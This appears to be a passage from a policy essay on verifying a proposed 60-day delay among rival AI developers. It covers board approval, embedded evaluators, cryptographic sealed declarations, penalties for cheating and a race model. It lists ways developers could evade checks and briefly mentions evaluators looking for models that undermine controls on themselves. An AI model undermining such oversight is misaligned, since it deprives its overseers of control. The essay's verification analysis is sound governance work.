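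- What happens on day 61 if the testers have found something dangerous?

Anthropic recently set a similar rule for itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model (Parekh, 2026; Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

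Anthropic has revealed part of its position. It will wait 14 days whatever its rivals do, far less than the 60 to 90 days it wants a law to require.

### Who can say yes for a developer

A's chief executive may sincerely want the delay and enter yes, but A's board could later reject it. Under American law, a chief executive can usually commit a company to ordinary business, but keeping its best model from its own researchers for two months is unusual enough that the board would probably have to approve. If each of the four boards has an 80% chance of backing its chief executive, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a match would fail more often than not even if all four chief executives had answered honestly.

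Even a board's decision may be reversed. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Shareholders matter too, although they may object to a delay less than managers fear. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its 14-day wait and its training delay. That rise covers only one morning of trading, and the wait was much shorter than 60 days.

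Governments can hold yet another position. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A chief executive who wants to slow down would need at least the tolerance of a government that wants to press ahead. If D is Chinese, Beijing could overrule whatever D's managers entered.

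Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access shows what a rival risks by relying on one person's word. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot under agreements with four organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but pointed out that OpenAI measured it against the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Altman may have meant what he said, and OpenAI may still expand the access. But a rival that had given evaluators employee-like access in return would have received less than it expected.

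The protocol could therefore ask how far each yes has got:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No |
| 1 | The chief executive would recommend the delay |
| 2 | The board has approved it |
| 3 | The board has approved it, and the government has agreed not to interfere |

The developers would learn only the lowest of the four numbers. If it is 1, they have good reason to consult their boards, and if it is 3, they can start. Signed commitments that the protocol releases on a match would fit the second level. Each higher level makes a match more reliable but requires more people to know beforehand.

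Approval can also lapse. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalize its voluntary steps over time, so for now they last only as long as its managers keep choosing them.

### What outsiders can check

Some parts of the 60-day delay are much easier to check than others:

| Part of the delay | Who could check it | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| No public release for 60 days | Anyone | It could hardly do so |
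| Outside testers have access | The testers | By limiting what they see |
| The developer declares every model that qualifies | People inside the company, and perhaps its testers | By keeping a model secret, so that its 60 days never start |
| Nobody uses the new model to build the next one | People or equipment inside the company | By letting a few engineers use it quietly |

Unfortunately, the release date matters least. Brinton estimates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. If the developers checked only release dates, A could use its new model in private for 60 days and still appear to comply. Brinton suggests letting companies do AI research only with models they have already released. This rule is simpler, but someone would still have to check which models the engineers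 were using.

Internal use also carries risks. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies often have not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). Testing a model shortly before its release can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

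OpenAI's pilot gives some idea of what insiders could check. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, looking for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The research group Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Neither group's job is to find out whether a model helped build the next one, but Apollo's team would be well placed to do it.

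Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. A could claim that between 1 March and 29 April nobody used its new model to write code, produce data or grade answers for the next one. The evaluators would search A's records and interview its engineers. They could disprove the claim with one log entry, but they would have to see everything to be sure it was true.

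OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publish the limits of Apollo's access. A to D should adopt the same term. If A's evaluators reported that they had not been inside one of A's data centers, B, C and D could judge how far to trust the check.

### Which measures are worth matching on

If nobody can detect cheating, an agreement is unlikely to change much, as Harack and colleagues point out. They assessed which agreements between countries could be verified:

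| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting AI emergencies by computer and responding | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

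The ban on using a new model to build the next one governs computing in data centers, so by this assessment the US and China couldn't verify it today. But the researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that a country could spread its training over many small data centers and that its military and intelligence agencies would be using AI for secret work. Three American companies could manage with less stringent verification because they have courts, employees who might disclose violations, and on-site evaluators.

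For countries, Harack and colleagues suggest adding equipment to data center networks that makes a cryptographic commitment to all the traffic. The parties could later open the traffic inside a neutral data center, where a program would check it against the rules and report only the result. The researchers think companies could build this equipment in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years. But they say nobody yet knows how hard or costly it would be to install the equipment widely. Human inspectors could start sooner, but the researchers wouldn't rely on them alone.

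A, B and C could therefore match on the full delay now and use embedded evaluators to check it. With D in China, all four might do better to match first on measures they can already verify, such as sharing what they know about AI risks. They could also pool money to develop the equipment needed to verify the delay.

### A declaration in a sealed envelope

Arms negotiators face a similar problem. The US has asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear sites, but North Korea fears that this would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a way for it to commit to the whole list at the start and reveal one site at a time:

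1. North Korea writes an entry for each site, including its location and what it contains. It adds a secret random number, so that nobody can guess an entry and confirm the guess by hashing it. It also adds a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the entry is recent.
2. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
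3. It hands over the last hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.
4. To open a site later, it reveals that entry and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the last one. With four sites, opening Site 4 takes the hash of Site 3 and the combined hash of Sites 1 and 2. If the result matches the paper, Site 4 was on the list from the beginning, and the inspectors have learned nothing about the other three.

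North Korea could still leave a site out. Philippe and colleagues therefore cover a map of the country with points roughly a mile apart and give each point its own place in the tree. There are 151,200 points, but experts expect only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly every entry would record that nothing is there. If the US became suspicious of a location, North Korea would have to open the entry for it. Inspectors would visit in due course if the entry listed a site, and would carry out a special inspection if it didn't.

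Developers A to D could use the same method to connect a match to its verification. When a developer enters its yes, it would also hand over the final hash of a declaration that lists its data centers, the models it is training and their dates. The developers would open their entries only after a match, a few at a time and starting with the least sensitive, and inspectors would check them. D could still lie about its willingness, but it could not rewrite its declaration later to fit what the inspectors had found.

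The developers could also seal records during the delay. Suppose D seals an entry describing what its new model did in each of the 1,440 hours in 60 days, and the model did forbidden work in 72 of those hours. Inspectors who open 50 entries at random have a 93% chance of opening at least one from those 72 hours. But this helps only if the entries are true or the inspectors can compare them with something else. In North Korea, inspectors could count the missiles. In a data center, they would need an independent record, such as one from the network equipment.

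Philippe and colleagues also describe linking successive declarations by including each one's hash in the next, so that D couldn't quietly change its record for day 12 on day 50. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops a related system in which countries can challenge each other's past commitments about their warheads.

Sealed declarations can also support one-sided promises. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) considers a country that limits its silo-based missiles without a treaty. Public random numbers would determine which silos it had to show were empty, and satellites would photograph them. Anthropic could similarly support its 14-day wait by letting random numbers determine which usage records an evaluator opens.

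### If somebody breaks the agreement

Suppose D starts using its new model on day 10 and the others find out on day 50, so D has gained 40 days. The simplest response is for A, B and C to stop waiting too. They can do this without a court, but it ends the delay they wanted.

If the other developers resumed their own work immediately, that would be a bad response to a false alarm. If inspectors check four developers every day for 60 days, they make 240 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 91%. The developers therefore need intermediate steps. They could ask D for an explanation, then send in inspectors, then make D wait an extra day for each day it gained, and resume their own work only if D refused.

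The less likely inspectors are to catch cheating, the larger the penalty must be. If cheating is worth 6 to D and inspectors would catch it half of the time, the penalty must exceed 12 to deter D. If they would catch it only one time in five, it must exceed 30. Suing D might not work, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that illegally restrain trade. Instead, a neutral party could hold a deposit that D forfeits if it is caught cheating.

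*Smart treaties* (2025) concludes that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party would have to arbitrate, although some researchers have hoped that software could collect such penalties. A program can release a deposit, but someone has to decide whether D's engineers used the model for safety research or to build its successor. The paper also finds that cryptocurrency, which such software needs, has many drawbacks compared with an escrow account in ordinary money.

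In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), Kaplow argues that members of these institutions comply only as long as the others do, but often aren't sure whether the others are complying. An institution's track record reduces this doubt. A to D could build one by starting with a 14-day delay and moving to 30 and then 60 days for later models. However, a short delay gives D less reason to cheat, so the others would learn less from D's good behavior.

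### Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

Verifying a delay can reveal how strong a rival's models are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how this knowledge affects the risk of a disaster.

In the model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, so safety slows it down. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and the winner uses the technology. It works safely with probability *s*; otherwise, a disaster affects both states equally. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the enmity between the two states.

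The effect of a small lead depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. A state that leads in performance by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 100% if *m* is infinite.

The researchers compare three situations, in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind is reluctant to cut corners.

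Learning the rival's capability as well has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little hope of catching up. But states that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. With infinite *m* and an enmity of 0.9, a leader that knows it is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If it is 0.45 ahead, the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 0.9 or more, it is zero.

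The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster for the same kind of race:

| Range of capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 3 | 13% | 27% |

When states know only their own capability, the danger comes from races in which both are weak, but when they also know their rival's, it comes from races in which the two are close. Widening the range of capabilities makes both kinds of race rarer, but the chance that both states are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

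Disclosure is therefore most dangerous when a small lead nearly decides the race, the rivals are bitter enemies and disclosure shows that they are nearly level. In less decisive races it tends to make things safer. In one of the paper's examples, disclosure starts to increase the danger at an *m* of about 6. Nobody knows what *m* is for AI, but it could be high if a slightly better model can build a much better one. The paper also finds that races are more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause harm too, and it seems likely that it can when all four developers use their newest models internally.

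The researchers illustrate both effects with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the US knew it was close behind and launched its own within four months. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and offered no proof, and the Americans, believing they were behind, built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

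In the race model, the states differ only in capability, and each already knows what the other wants. A match gives A a different kind of information, that B would wait if A did. In an assurance game, knowing this makes A more willing to wait, and the race model gives no reason to think that this knowledge is dangerous.

A developer's willingness can reveal something about its capability. A leader may find a joint delay more attractive because the delay would preserve its lead. Suppose developer A thinks developer B is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and that B would agree to a delay 80% of the time if it were ahead and 40% if it were behind. After a match, A should put the chance that B is ahead at two thirds.

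Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain seems to suggest the opposite. But the firms in their model can respond when a rival cheats, whereas the states in the race model choose their level of safety once and have no agreement to protect. Capability information is probably safest when developers already have an agreement that it can help enforce.

Before they reveal how strong their models are, A to D should therefore find out whether they are willing to accept the delay. Even after a match, evaluators could tell the rivals only whether each developer is keeping to the delay, without sharing its test scores. But the delay applies only to a model much stronger than the last, so when A starts its 60 days, B, C and D will still learn that A has such a model.
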